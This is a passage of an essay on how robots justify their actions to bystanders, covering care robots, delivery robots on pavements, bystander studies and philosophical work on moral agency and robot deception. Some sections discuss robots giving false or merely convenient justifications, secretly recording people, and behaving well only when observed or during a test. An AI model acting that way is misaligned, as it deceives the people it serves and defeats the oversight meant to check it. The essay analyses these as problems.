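The duty does not extend to the visitor. "Operator" covers the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine, so it would include a nurse who sends the robot on its rounds. It would not normally include the resident, although she is the person the robot stops. The regulation calls anyone in an area where a machine puts their health or safety at risk an "exposed person". The resident may be one when the robot rolls in front of her, and other clauses protect exposed persons from injury. But only operators must be told what the machine will do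 and why. This may be because the requirement appears in a list of ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress.

The clause also concerns planned actions, so it creates no duty to account for an action afterwards. It covers only self-evolving machines, a term that is missing from the regulation's list of definitions but that other clauses connect with machine learning. A robot running fixed, hand-written rules, like those in HERA, would probably fall outside it, even though its reasons are the easiest to state. Excluding such robots makes some sense, because operators can learn from a manual how a fixed machine behaves, while a machine that keeps learning may surprise them.

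For self-evolving machines, the regulation also requires something like an ethical black box. The control system must be able to record data about the safety-related decisions of its safety software, and the data must be kept for a year. They are kept only to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine meets the safety requirements. The clause does not give the resident, her family or the nursing home access to the data.

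*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show why access to explanations and records matters. A forklift driver's truck has an AI emergency brake, but when a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person and the brake doesn't engage. The driver gets no explanation, and neither he nor a safety representative has a record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or something else was at fault.

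Ståhl and Romani criticise the 2026 amendment, which removed machinery from the part of the EU's AI Act that applies directly to high-risk products. The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, and Ståhl and Romani fear that workers will have too little protection until then. They may be too pessimistic about the record, since a new forklift with a self-evolving braking system should have to keep one from January 2027. But the clause requiring that record would not give the driver a right to see it, so he could still be unable to clear his name.

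### Reasons that do not settle the matter

Even if the nursing home goes beyond what the law requires and buys a care robot that can justify its actions to anyone, the visitor still has to hear the justification. To use a "why did you just do that?" function, she would need to know that it exists, walk the length of the corridor and ask. Someone who only glances in from the stairs will do none of this. A spoken warning would reach more people because the robot can give it without being asked.

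A robot can harmlessly announce that it acted because of a puddle, but it should not tell strangers that a resident has fallen twice since Monday or that her new tablets make her dizzy, even when that is its best reason. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between transparency and privacy, giving the example of a robot teddy bear that might reveal personal information about a child while explaining itself. A care robot may therefore sometimes have to let a visitor think badly of it, or ask the visitor to speak to a nurse.

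A justification can also be persuasive and false. If naming a good value raises trust even among people who reject the action, it may do the same when the robot is lying. A companion robot that sends a resident's conversations to an advertiser could claim to record them so that nurses can notice early signs of illness, and observers might all admire that purpose. The IEEE draft excludes false and deceptive information, but that rule can help only after someone discovers the deception.

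It is harder to spot a sound justification that had nothing to do with why the robot acted. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the robot swerve in front of the resident, and there happens to be water round the corner. "There is water round the corner" is true, and under the home's rules it justifies blocking her. But the robot would have blocked her on a dry floor too, and may do so tomorrow. In Scanlon's terms, the water bears on whether the action was permissible, while the action's meaning depends on the agent's actual reasons. The visitor needs the justification to decide whether the robot may stand there now, and a true explanation to decide whether to rely on the robot next week. A robot that uses a language model to talk could easily produce the justification without having any access to the true explanation.

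An ethical black box would help here, because an investigator could compare what the robot told the visitor with what its sensors had detected. A log of the robot's reasons would be weaker evidence than the raw sensor readings. Winfield and colleagues report that people drafting the standard disagreed about whether systems should supply interpretations, since a system's account of events can introduce errors or bias. They also cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

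Even a true and complete justification won't persuade a visitor who rejects the principle behind it, but she can learn from it which rule she objects to. She can then complain to the manager who wrote the rule instead of arguing with the robot. If hearing the reason also makes her trust the robot more, the home should not treat that trust as agreement with the rule.

The robot might satisfy the visitor by saying, "I told your aunt about the water, and she asked me to stay here until the nurse comes." This justification appeals to the aunt's own choice, which the visitor cares about. But the robot can honestly give it only if it asked the aunt first, so its designers would have to change what it does in the corridor as well as what it says.

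## Delivery robots on city pavements

Delivery robots are mostly small boxes on wheels that find their own way from restaurant to customer, with remote staff who can take over when one has trouble. Unlike the visitor in the nursing home, who can find a nurse, someone who meets a delivery robot on the pavement usually has nobody to ask about it, because the customer and the company that runs it are both elsewhere. On a busy street, hundreds of people may pass a single robot in a day and form an opinion of it in a few seconds.

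### The robot on the kerb ramp

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street that runs through the University of Pittsburgh campus. She was a doctoral student in chemical engineering at the university and used a power wheelchair. On the far side, a Starship Technologies robot was sitting on the kerb ramp, the short slope between the road and the pavement. In an essay for CityLab (2019), Ackerman wrote that the robot did not cross with the other pedestrians and still had not moved when she reached the kerb and the walk signal was ending. The traffic light turned green while she was in the road. She panicked and drove up the kerb beside the ramp, which jolts her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway.

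She described this on Twitter, and less than two hours later the university announced that it had paused testing of the robots. According to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), a Starship spokesman apologised on the Tuesday, saying that the robots should wait behind the ramp and blaming a mapping error at that junction. That evening, after reviewing video from the robot's camera, Starship issued a second statement without an apology. As Moss reports in *Food robot testing has resumed*, the company said the video showed Ackerman travelling "past the robot without stopping". It still changed its map to leave more room at the junction, and testing restarted that Friday with people supervising.

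The two accounts conflict on whether Ackerman stopped, since she writes in her essay that she was sitting in the street as the light changed. Even if she did not stop, the video does not show that the ramp was usable, because a wheelchair can get past a robot by swerving and climbing the kerb. Ackerman stood by the word "trapped", and Pittsburgh City Paper reports that she meant she had to change her path. The episode also shows a weakness in relying on a robot's recordings to settle disputes. The robot had something like the ethical black box that Winfield and Jirotka want, but the company under criticism held the recording and announced what was on it.

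Two other wheelchair users reported similar trouble. Heather Tomko, who worked at the university, told The Pitt News that on the same day a robot in the middle of the pavement had left her no room to pass. According to The Spoon, Alisa Grishman said a Starship robot had blocked her on a pavement earlier that month.

### How waiting can put someone in danger

Ackerman thought the robot was waiting for a safe moment to cross. In a tweet reprinted by Food On Demand, she wrote that if the robot does not sense one before the lights change, the person who needs the ramp has to stay in moving traffic.

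If she was right, the robot was following a rule that every child learns, to stay out of the road until it is safe. The rule protects whoever is waiting and normally causes no problem for other people, since someone walking the other way can step round the robot and up the kerb. A wheelchair user needs the ramp to get off the road, so the robot kept her in danger there by waiting at the ramp for its own safety.

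A robot that predicts the results of its actions could do better, but only if it has the right facts. Winfield's consequence engine scores standing still in the same way as any other move, so it could in principle detect that waiting endangers somebody. But if the engine modelled a human as someone who walks in a straight line and can step up a kerb, it would predict that Ackerman reaches the pavement safely and give standing still a danger score of zero.

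Most onlookers would probably have made the same mistake. A small white robot waiting at the lights looks considerate, and Ackerman said that people who see the robots don't think about the problems they cause for people like her. This is the reverse form of the gap, in which an action looks acceptable but is wrong. The person who objected on Forbes Avenue understood the situation better than the robot or anyone else there, whereas the person who objects in the corridor can't see the water.

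### What the law requires

Pennsylvania passed a law on these robots a year later. Act 106 took effect on 30 January 2021 and calls them personal delivery devices. According to PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, a guide from the state's transport department, the robots count as pedestrians and have the same rights, with a few exceptions. PennDOT's *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* shows that the amended definition of "pedestrian" also names people in wheelchairs, so the law puts Ackerman and the robot in the same category. The main duties, some of them from *Section 8518* of the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes (2020), are these:

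- The robot must yield the right of way to all pedestrians and cyclists in pedestrian areas.
- On a road or its shoulder, it must travel in the same direction as the traffic.
- It can be at most 32 inches wide, 42 inches long and 72 inches high (81 by 107 by 183 cm).
- It must have brakes that can bring it to a complete stop, and a white lamp to light its path.

Jefferson, a lawyer who has summarised the act, adds that the robot can weigh up to 500 pounds (227 kg) empty and that its operator needs state authorisation.

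This law may not have helped Ackerman. Yielding usually means letting someone else go first, and a robot that stops on a ramp isn't going ahead of anyone. A court could reasonably decide that blocking the only way off the road is a failure to yield, but a programmer who reads "yield" as "stop when a person is near" would write software that does what the robot on Forbes Avenue did. The size limits are also a problem, because a wheelchair is roughly 70 cm wide and can't pass a robot of the maximum width on a pavement much narrower than a metre and a half.

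Pittsburgh City Paper reports that Amazon, FedEx and other delivery companies had promoted laws allowing delivery robots across the United States, while accessibility advocates and labour unions opposed them. Ten states and Washington, D.C., had explicitly allowed the robots by March 2021, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021). Jefferson notes that Pennsylvania's act limits how towns and cities can regulate the robots, so a resident of Pittsburgh or Philadelphia who wants them gone may need to persuade the state legislature instead of the city council.

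San Francisco's Board of Supervisors had set much stricter rules in December 2017. It kept delivery robots off most of the city's pavements and let companies test them only with a permit, in a few industrial districts, with at most nine robots citywide and a human operator close to each one. An operator on Forbes Avenue could have pulled the robot off the ramp in a second or two. Starship's robots had handlers walking behind them until shortly before the incident. The drawback for companies is that a person who has to walk beside the robot could carry the food instead.

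### A jam, a standoff and a protest

Complaints about delivery robots call for different remedies, although people often lump them together. Some complaints are about malfunctions. Others are about robots that work as designed and within the law but behave in ways people dislike. A third kind is about robots being on the pavement at all.

The Chicago incident of 2026 was a malfunction. On Monday 31 August, a woman out for a run filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots blocking the pavement, and the video spread widely that week. In a statement printed in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco said that a "sidewalk deployment error" had made several robots reroute at the same moment as they left their station for the day. The company apologised and said that its staff had cleared the robots within minutes, and that it had fixed the routing problem and added safeguards.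 Two robots, one from Coco and one from its rival Serve Robotics, had crashed into Chicago bus shelters earlier in the year. Nobody defended any of this as correct behaviour. The runner and Coco agreed that the robots shouldn't have blocked the pavement, so the rules and people's judgement didn't conflict.

A delivery robot can appear to behave badly even when it works as intended. In *Waymo Money, Waymo Problems*, published in New York Review of Architecture, a writer describes twice seeing a person move aside for a robot on a narrow pavement when a crash looked imminent. Someone from the company did not dispute this but said that the robot does yield, by slowing down near people and stopping before it hits them. The company calls this the "cone of politeness". "If they yield to us, we'll go," he said. "Otherwise, we'll sit there forever." He added that the robot would get out of the way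 of a wheelchair that needed the full width, and that a human operator would take over if there was no room.

On this account, people end up yielding to the robot even though it keeps to its duty to yield. It would stop for a pedestrian who stood her ground, but she doesn't know that and would have to risk being hit to find out, so she moves. A robot could drive lawfully all day while everyone it met got out of its way. A Chicago pedestrian quoted in *Make Room for Robots* (Moe and Andrews, 2026) recalled the bright headlights of an approaching robot and said that "we instinctively got out of its way". Such headlights are partly for pedestrians' safety, and Pennsylvania requires delivery robots to have one.

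This is a clear case of a permissible action that looks wrong, largely because observers are missing a fact, as with the wet floor. Pulling over early would show people that the robot will give way, and would add a few seconds to its trip.

A robot that stops for pedestrians can also block their way. Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer who campaigns for disability rights, describes meeting a robot while out with her guide dog, Mylo. She hoped it would detect a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was, and Mylo sat down. A robot that freezes near people is safe for anyone who can see it and walk round it, but Girma needed it to move, and it apparently wasn't going to. In Chicago, a standoff with a robot unnerved Josh Robertson, a father of two, so much that he started a petition, as a neighbour of his recounts in Briefly's *My neighborhood is pushing back against sidewalk delivery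 robots*. The neighbour's own children had waved and giggled at the first robot they saw, which was pink and looked like an overgrown toy.

Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications at the University of Pennsylvania, regularly stands in front of the robots that began delivering for Uber Eats in Philadelphia in March 2026, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026). On 14 October she met one on her way home and stood in front of it for what she called "quite a long time". Police officers asked her to step aside and arrested her for disorderly conduct when she repeatedly refused. She plans to contest the charge, Wilkins reports in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (2026). She says the robots are taking human couriers' jobs and that the First Amendment protects her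 protest.

The robot did nothing wrong during this encounter, and Marvin doesn't claim it did. State law requires it to yield to pedestrians, and it waited. She objects to the companies that sent a machine instead of paying a person, so she is hardly judging the robot's action. In Moor's terms, she is questioning whether the robot should have the job, not its competence.

One way to sort such complaints is to ask whether people would still make them if the robot worked exactly as designed, and then whether a better design would resolve them.

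| Complaint | If the robot worked as designed | If the design were more considerate |
|---|---|---|
| Coco robots jam a pavement | Disappears | Disappears |
| People jump aside for a robot that would have stopped | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| Robots replace human couriers | Remains | Remains |

It is harder to tell whether the Pittsburgh case was a malfunction or a design fault. Starship first described it as a malfunction, saying the robot should have waited behind the ramp. Ackerman doubted that a robot could wait to cross anywhere without causing the same problem. If she was right, the design was at fault, and correcting the map at one junction would not be enough. A company has reason to prefer the first explanation, since it can correct an error quickly and announce the fix.

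A malfunction can also bring out complaints that have little to do with it. According to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026), residents responded to the Chicago video by complaining about robots blocking pavements and other places that pedestrians need. Coco's new safeguards may well prevent another jam, but they do not address the objections of people who never wanted the robots in Lincoln Park. Other companies may also suffer, since people readily judge all AIs by the actions of one.

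People also disagree about a robot that is simply driving along. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described one robot's trip through the city in May. A man patted it and told it he loved it, a woman muttered that it was "creepy as hell", and schoolchildren surrounded it shouting "clanker", a slang insult for robots, before a passer-by shooed them away. The robot behaved in much the same way towards everyone it passed, so the differences came from the people. Earlier that spring, the newspaper's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) had reported attacks on two robots within two weeks, one of which ended up on its side.

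### Two rubbish bins in Manhattan

News reports tend to cover dramatic encounters. The best recent evidence on ordinary ones comes from *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, by Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025). They mounted two rubbish bins, one for recycling and one for general waste, on motorised bases and sent them round the tables of Astor Place, a busy plaza in Manhattan, for ten hours over two weeks in the autumn of 2022. The bins looked autonomous, but two researchers sitting nearby steered them with joysticks. There were no explanatory signs. Cameras on the bins recorded 274 interactions, and another researcher interviewed 65 individuals or groups afterwards.

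People read meaning into movements that had none. Some asked a bin whether it wanted their rubbish and took a wobble as a yes, when it had only rolled over a bump. One girl threw something in and thought the bin had rejected it when a technical problem delayed its response.

In another recording, one bin got stuck and the other bumped into it to free it. A girl watching asked whether they were fighting. A woman who had used the bins earlier thanked one for its service, then told it to stop hitting its friend. She was presumably joking, but the rescue did look like an assault to them, and they couldn't have known from the bump alone that it was meant to help.

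In the interviews, many people wanted to know who had put the bins there, why, and who would see the video. Fourteen raised concerns about privacy. Others worried about jobs, or about whether the bins would help or hinder people in wheelchairs. Bu and colleagues conclude that people were responding to the idea of using robots as bins and its social implications, as well as to the machines, and that knowing more about the project would have changed how people treated the bins.

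One man followed a bin, demanding to know who was responsible for it. After a passer-by said that she loved the bins, he pulled it over and walked off. Bu and colleagues assume that he associated it with surveillance. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because he didn't say so and nobody interviewed him. It is clearer that he wasn't reacting to anything the bin had done. The girl who asked about the fight had also asked a bystander whose bins they were, but he didn't know. Both she and the man could have learned this from a name on the side of the bins. Starship's robots in Pittsburgh were also unmarked, according to Ackerman, who had to find out whose they were.

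The study probably overstates how friendly the public is. The researchers interviewed only people who had interacted with a bin and were willing to talk, which leaves out anyone who changed route to avoid one. Skilled human drivers also controlled the bins and had instructions to be socially appropriate, whereas most delivery robots have to behave appropriately without a driver for much of the time.

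### Asking a passer-by for help

Sometimes the robot lacks a fact that onlookers know. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mention a delivery robot that hesitated at a crime scene in 2022 and then drove under the police tape. This surprised the onlookers, any of whom could have told it not to. Yu and colleagues built a robot that would ask people in such a situation.

The robot was a white box about 60 cm high with an "on delivery" sign, and a researcher controlled it remotely. The team staged situations in which an ambiguous obstacle seemed to have stopped it, such as a puddle with leaves in it, whose reflections can confuse computer vision. A pair of lenses like binoculars then flipped open on top. Anyone who bent down and looked in saw the robot's view of the scene with the confusing object coloured in, a description of the problem and a request for help, which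 they could answer by speaking. In an earlier laboratory study, people had found it impolite when a robot asked for help out loud, so the researchers hid the message and hoped that curiosity would work better.

Yu and colleagues tried this in three places over nine days. At first most people walked past and paid little attention. The team added a flagpole that waved and pointed, which made no great difference, and then a two-note beep. They conclude that involving bystanders could help robots out of difficulties and make the public more willing to accept them. The first claim seems right for people who stop. The second is less certain, because someone curious enough to look into a robot's peephole probably had little against robots to begin with.

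The design also suits some people much better than others. Girma could not use a screen behind a lens, and many wheelchair users could not bend down to it. A robot waiting for a curious passer-by is also an obstacle on the pavement until one stops. Yu and colleagues acknowledge a question of fairness too, since people who free a company's robot are doing unpaid work for the company. Marvin would presumably add that the courier the robot replaced did not need help getting through leaves.

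Still, the peephole shows a bystander what the robot has detected, which the planners and permissibility tests do not. A care robot could do the same for the visitor with a screen showing the water round the corner. If the screen were at eye level, the visitor would not need to bend down.

### When bystanders speak for the robot

Onlookers judge robots and also tell each other what a robot is doing. For *Playing the Robot's Advocate* (2025), Rudaz and Licoppe recorded 200 conversations between visitors and the humanoid robot Pepper at a science museum in Paris in July 2022, half in the entrance hall and half in a laboratory open to the public. They analysed exchanges line by line, looking for moments when the conversation went wrong and a bystander explained the robot's behaviour in a way that made sense of it.

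In one, a man asked Pepper for a joke and got no answer. Two women behind him explained that it hadn't finished its dance and that he was disturbing it. Pepper told him that if he wanted it to stop dancing, he should say so. He did, and Pepper replied that it couldn't stop because it wasn't dancing. Everybody laughed, and one of the women attributed the string of errors to a sense of humour, saying that Pepper was trolling him.

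Rudaz and Licoppe argue that a robot's apparent social skill is partly the work of the people around it. They describe a recurring practice but do not say how often it occurred. Museum visitors who have chosen to chat with a humanoid are also likely to be more generous than commuters stuck behind a delivery robot. In Manhattan, one person praised the bins just before another attacked them. But if people on a pavement do speak up for robots in this way, a company could mistake their tact for its robot's competence. A bystander who explains the robot's behaviour may also give a false reason, which the next person then acts on.

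In another of the Paris recordings, Pepper had just explained where its name came from when a young girl jumped towards it, laughing. Pepper said "pardon?", and she protested that she hadn't said anything. The two adults with her said that the robot had introduced itself and she should do the same, so she politely told it her name. Pepper is programmed to say "pardon?" whenever it hears a sound but can't make out any words, and had not been waiting for an introduction.

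## If a robot looks moral, is that enough?

The adults in Paris credited Pepper with good manners because it produced one word at the right moment. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2009) argues that people judge each other's morality in much the same way, by how they come across. He thinks a sufficiently convincing robot could take part in moral life on the same terms. If so, whether the visitor may treat a robot as a moral agent would depend partly on the impression it makes on her.

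### From other minds to robot minds

Coeckelbergh starts from what he calls the standard account, in which a moral agent must choose freely, know right from wrong and be conscious. His argument for setting it aside goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can verify whether a particular robot meets these conditions.
2. Nobody can verify it of another human either, a difficulty that philosophers call the problem of other minds.
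3. People still trust, blame and punish each other, and they go by appearances when they do. Even a court deciding whether a killer was responsible can only reconstruct how he appeared.
4. So moral life already manages without access to anyone's inner states.
5. If a robot appears to be a moral agent, people are therefore justified in treating it as one, to the extent that it appears so.

He calls this status "virtual" moral agency, and it brings virtual responsibility and virtual blame. In his view, a robot that looked unhappy when scolded would be punished enough. He thinks some impressions are better than others, since people can reconstruct a crime carefully or carelessly. He also thought no robot of the time appeared to be a moral agent, and that none was likely to soon. Until one does, he would blame the users and designers when something goes wrong.

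The second step is weaker than it looks. I can't see into my neighbour's mind, but I know that I am conscious and that she has the same kind of brain and childhood as I do. That gives me a reason to trust her behaviour as a sign of what she feels, and the reason doesn't extend to a robot. Coeckelbergh could reply that nobody reasons this way before trusting a neighbour. That is true, but a practice can depend on facts that nobody thinks about. Shopkeepers accept banknotes on appearance, which works because forgeries are rare. He writes that the challenge for a designer is to create an artificial actor that produces the appearance of moral agency. If companies take up that challenge, the appearance will become much weaker evidence.

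The argument also applies only to some of what is inside a robot. An engineer can check whether a companion robot is recording, though it may never be possible to check whether it feels remorse. The robot's cameras, memory and network traffic are hidden from the people in the room, but they are far easier to examine than a nurse's motives. So even if Coeckelbergh is right about consciousness, it doesn't follow that anyone should rely on appearances to judge where a resident's conversations end up.

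### Robots like psychopaths

Coeckelbergh has a further reason to want robots that appear emotional. In 2010 he warned that robots that could only follow rules would be like psychopaths, and dangerous because they would lack full moral agency. He repeated the warning about autonomous military robots in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (Coeckelbergh, 2011). He thinks moral judgement requires emotion to pick out what matters in a situation, and that no list of rules can replace it. For example, anyone capable of fear would have avoided the smart home's mistake of banning evacuation during a fire.

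Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, examines how far the comparison between AI systems and psychopaths holds. Both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and both can pursue a goal rationally. The causes differ, because a psychopath is a conscious human being with impaired emotional responses, while there is not enough evidence that AI systems feel anything at all. She describes studies in which psychopaths failed to distinguish moral violations, such as hurting someone, from conventional ones, such as talking in class. A robot with a flat list of forbidden actions would have the same limitation, though a designer can reduce it by giving the actions different weights.

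Coeckelbergh doubted that robots could have real emotions, so he proposed that they learn to appear emotional and fully moral. This is an odd remedy for psychopathy, because some psychopaths already appear that way. Nerantzi has in mind "successful" psychopaths, who lack empathy but are rational and strategic enough to get what they want. The standard clinical checklist for psychopathy includes superficial charm and manipulativeness. She quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed as a psychopath, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only through words, reading and imagination. A stiff, rule-bound robot at least looks like what it is, but giving it a compassionate manner without compassion would make it more like the psychopaths whom people fail to notice.

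Coeckelbergh could answer that a robot that responds appropriately in every situation does no harm, whatever inner states it lacks. That seems right, provided "every situation" includes those nobody sees. But a robot that has only learned to appear moral to observers has learned nothing about how to behave when nobody is watching.

### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted it into a moral Turing test, in which the conversation is about morality and the machine passes if judges can identify it no better than by chance. One attraction is that people who disagree about ethical theory could still agree on the result.

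Allen and his co-authors saw problems with their own proposal. Because some people think an agent's actions matter more than its ability to give reasons, they suggested that judges could compare descriptions of actions instead. Judges might also identify the machine because it behaved better than the human, so they described a comparative version in which the judge says which of the two is less moral. The machine passes if judges don't pick it more often than they pick the human.

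In either version that uses descriptions, whoever writes them decides how much the judge knows, so what they leave out can affect the verdict. "The carer stood in the resident's way and would not let her pass" sounds bad whether the carer is a nurse or a robot. Adding "because the floor round the corner was wet" would make both look much better.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave the language model GPT-4 a form of the test in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They had 299 US adults compare its moral evaluations with ones written by people. Without knowing the source, participants rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the author seemed. When asked which ones a computer had written, they did better than chance. So GPT-4 passed the comparative version but failed the original one, possibly because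 its answers were too good.

In this contest, GPT-4 only wrote about right and wrong. The models that Sun and colleagues tested behaved much worse when controlling a robot's grippers than in conversation.

In *Against the moral Turing test*, the roboticists Arnold and Scheutz (2016) reject imitation as a basis for evaluating a machine's morality. A machine can pass an imitation test by deceiving the judges, or by giving answers they like for bad reasons. The test can also reward a machine for performing worse than it could. For example, a robot that can spot a fall and call for help in a fifth of a second should not have to slow to human speed to pass.

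They propose verification instead. Designers would build the robot to represent its norms explicitly and to make decisions from them by a process that people can inspect and that reliably indicates how the robot will behave. Verification is meant to establish what a robot will do before it acts, whereas records such as Winfield and Jirotka's ethical black box help people find out afterwards what happened.

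Verification suits software like HERA, whose principles anyone can read. Verifying a language model is much harder because it doesn't store its norms as a list, so a designer who wanted a verifiable robot might have to leave the decisions to a separate, simpler program. Verification also doesn't show whether the norms are good. The smart home might well have passed, because it applied its designers' principle correctly.

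Philosophers still debate the moral Turing test. Bohn defends it in *The Moral Turing Test*. Diane Proudfoot published a response in 2024, and Bohn replied in 2025. Making the test longer and including more of the machine's conduct would improve it. But the judges could still assess only the conduct they were shown, so a machine that behaves well during the test and differently elsewhere would pass.

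### Three robot lies

A robot can mislead people about different things. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, counts a signal from a robot as deceptive if it violates the expectations people normally attach to such a signal, usually by being false or misleading, and if this serves some further purpose of the robot or of somebody behind it. The signal can be speech, movement or appearance. He then distinguishes deception by its subject:

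- **External state deception** is about the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell a treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability or inner state that it has. An example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while it films them with another camera.

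In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) wrote a story for each kind of deception and gave each of 498 people one of the three. In the first, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her home robot when her husband will be back. He died about three years ago, but the robot tells her he will be home soon. In the second, a robot in a home goods shop is carrying a sofa with a colleague, Anita. The robot can't feel anything, but it says it will be sore tomorrow, so Anita tells it to stop and fetches another worker. In the third, Alex is staying in a rented house where a robot housekeeper secretly records video while seeming only to clean.

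Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said how they would justify its behaviour.

| What the robot did | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Gave one of the common justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied about Maria's husband | +22.7 | 62.4 | 58% |
| Complained of soreness it couldn't feel | −39.3 | 60.4 | 27% |
| Hid that it was recording | −74.6 | 78.3 | 24% |

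People thought the first two robots were about equally deceptive, but approval of them differed by 62 points, so dishonesty alone doesn't explain the difference. Most justifications of the lie to Maria were about preventing harm or sparing her feelings. Approval also varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of about 59 points for Maria's robot, so many people disapproved of that lie too.

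Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that these results are about three particular stories. The lie to Maria protects her, while the complaint about soreness leaves another worker carrying a sofa. People might have approved of a robot that pretended to be fond of Maria to calm her down, but they surely wouldn't have approved of one that lied to her about the price of a new mattress. Only 60% to 72% of participants, depending on the story, clearly named the intended deception when asked what behaviour they had been thinking about.

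The hidden camera's low score of −74.6 is also the judgement of readers, who know about the recording when Alex doesn't. Alex sees a robot doing the housework and would probably have nothing against it. The study didn't measure what someone in Alex's position would think, but the gap between that view and the readers' is widest here, since almost nobody who knows about the recording defends it.

Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. Rosero and colleagues describe a report in MIT Technology Review that test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had taken pictures of people at home, including young children and people on the toilet. Contractors labelled the pictures for use as training data, and some ended up in social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, replied that the people had agreed to the filming. They may have done so in a long user agreement, but seeing a vacuum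 cleaner in the bathroom would not remind them of it.

Participants also said whether anybody besides the robot had been deceptive. In the story of the hidden camera, 80% thought so, and most of them named the owner or manager of the house. In each of the other two stories, at least three-quarters thought nobody else was involved. The result for the shop story is surprising because the story explains that a research group had introduced the robot to see how workers would adjust to it, yet only one participant named the researchers. Danaher recommends always asking whose purposes a robot's signals serve, which he calls the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which one man woos a woman with another man's letters. People seem far less likely to ask it when a robot is only making conversation than when a landlord has an obvious motive for spying.

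### When a robot pretends to feel

Danaher thinks that what he calls superficial state deception usually isn't deception. He bases this on ethical behaviourism, his view that a robot's outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone can have about its feelings and intentions, at least for ethical purposes. His partner can't observe his love directly, so she has to judge it by what he does. By the same reasoning, if a robot behaves in every way as though it cares for someone, that person should treat the care as genuine. He doesn't think the lack of a biological brain would override this evidence.

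This resembles Coeckelbergh's argument, but Danaher thinks that beliefs about a robot's feelings can be right or wrong, and he requires the behavioural evidence for them to be consistent and complete. A pair of painted eyes doesn't show that a robot can see. An observer should check whether the robot follows her round the room and can describe what she is wearing. Similarly, a robot that tells a resident it cares about her but acts against her interests is a false friend, because its behaviour is inconsistent.

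On this view, Anita should have tested the robot's complaint. If the robot had lifted the next sofa without slowing down, she would have had good reason to ignore the complaint. But if its makers had programmed it to limp convincingly for the rest of the week, ethical behaviourism would imply that she should believe it was sore, even though in the story it feels nothing. Danaher could say that she would be justified but mistaken. That answer leaves out the programmers, who knew more than she did. Their reasons for programming the limp matter even if she had no better evidence. *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* raises a related objection, that Danaher presents an ethical theory without considering whether this kind of deception is right or wrong.

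Danaher is much stricter about hidden abilities, because he thinks concealing them can amount to betrayal. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's contrast between "thin" relations, such as a purchase, and "thick" ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. A companion robot that shares someone's daily life and jokes can build a thick relation with that person, and it breaks that loyalty if it then passes their conversations to an advertiser. Danaher points out that if the friendship was fake from the start, it is hard to say what the robot has betrayed. His explanation therefore depends on accepting that the robot's outward friendliness was genuine.

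That is a lot to accept in order to condemn a hidden microphone, and people seem able to condemn one without accepting it. Alex had just arrived at the rented house and had no friendship with the housekeeper, yet the story about the recording got the lowest approval of the three. The breach of privacy is enough to explain that. Betrayal may also matter when the robot has been a companion for many years, but the experiment included no such robot.

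In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) consider deception from the perspective of the person who ends up with a false belief. They disagree with Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who hold that deception requires an intention to create such a belief. The Sharkeys reply that a viceroy butterfly deceives birds without intending to, because its markings are like those of the inedible monarch. Care homes give some people with dementia a baby doll that was made to amuse children, and some of them come to believe it is a real baby and give up their bed for it. By the same reasoning, a robot deceives anyone it leads to believe that it loves them, even if its designers only wanted it to be good company.

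The Sharkeys would judge each use of such deception by its likely effects on people and society, whatever the makers intended. They don't conclude that it is always wrong, since a robotic seal called Paro can comfort people with dementia. But they expect some harm from robots that seem to care. An older woman's relatives may visit less often because she has her robot, and she may tell it things that it passes on. Robots that seem to understand can also do harm, because people may give them decisions the robots can't make well. The Sharkeys are particularly worried about robots that encourage the belief that robots can make moral decisions.

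Coeckelbergh's proposal faces a serious practical difficulty. If a robot looks like a moral agent, managers are more likely to leave it alone with a confused resident or put it in charge of a classroom. No one finds out until it is already working there whether it can tell a child doing crafts with scissors from one poking them into a toaster.

Some of the evidence for these harms is indirect. No ethics committee would let researchers leave babies with robots for months, so Sharkey and Sharkey turn to children in Romanian orphanages and to monkeys raised with artificial mothers. Those cases show how damaging it is to grow up without enough care, but not that a false belief about a robot harms a child who also has attentive parents.

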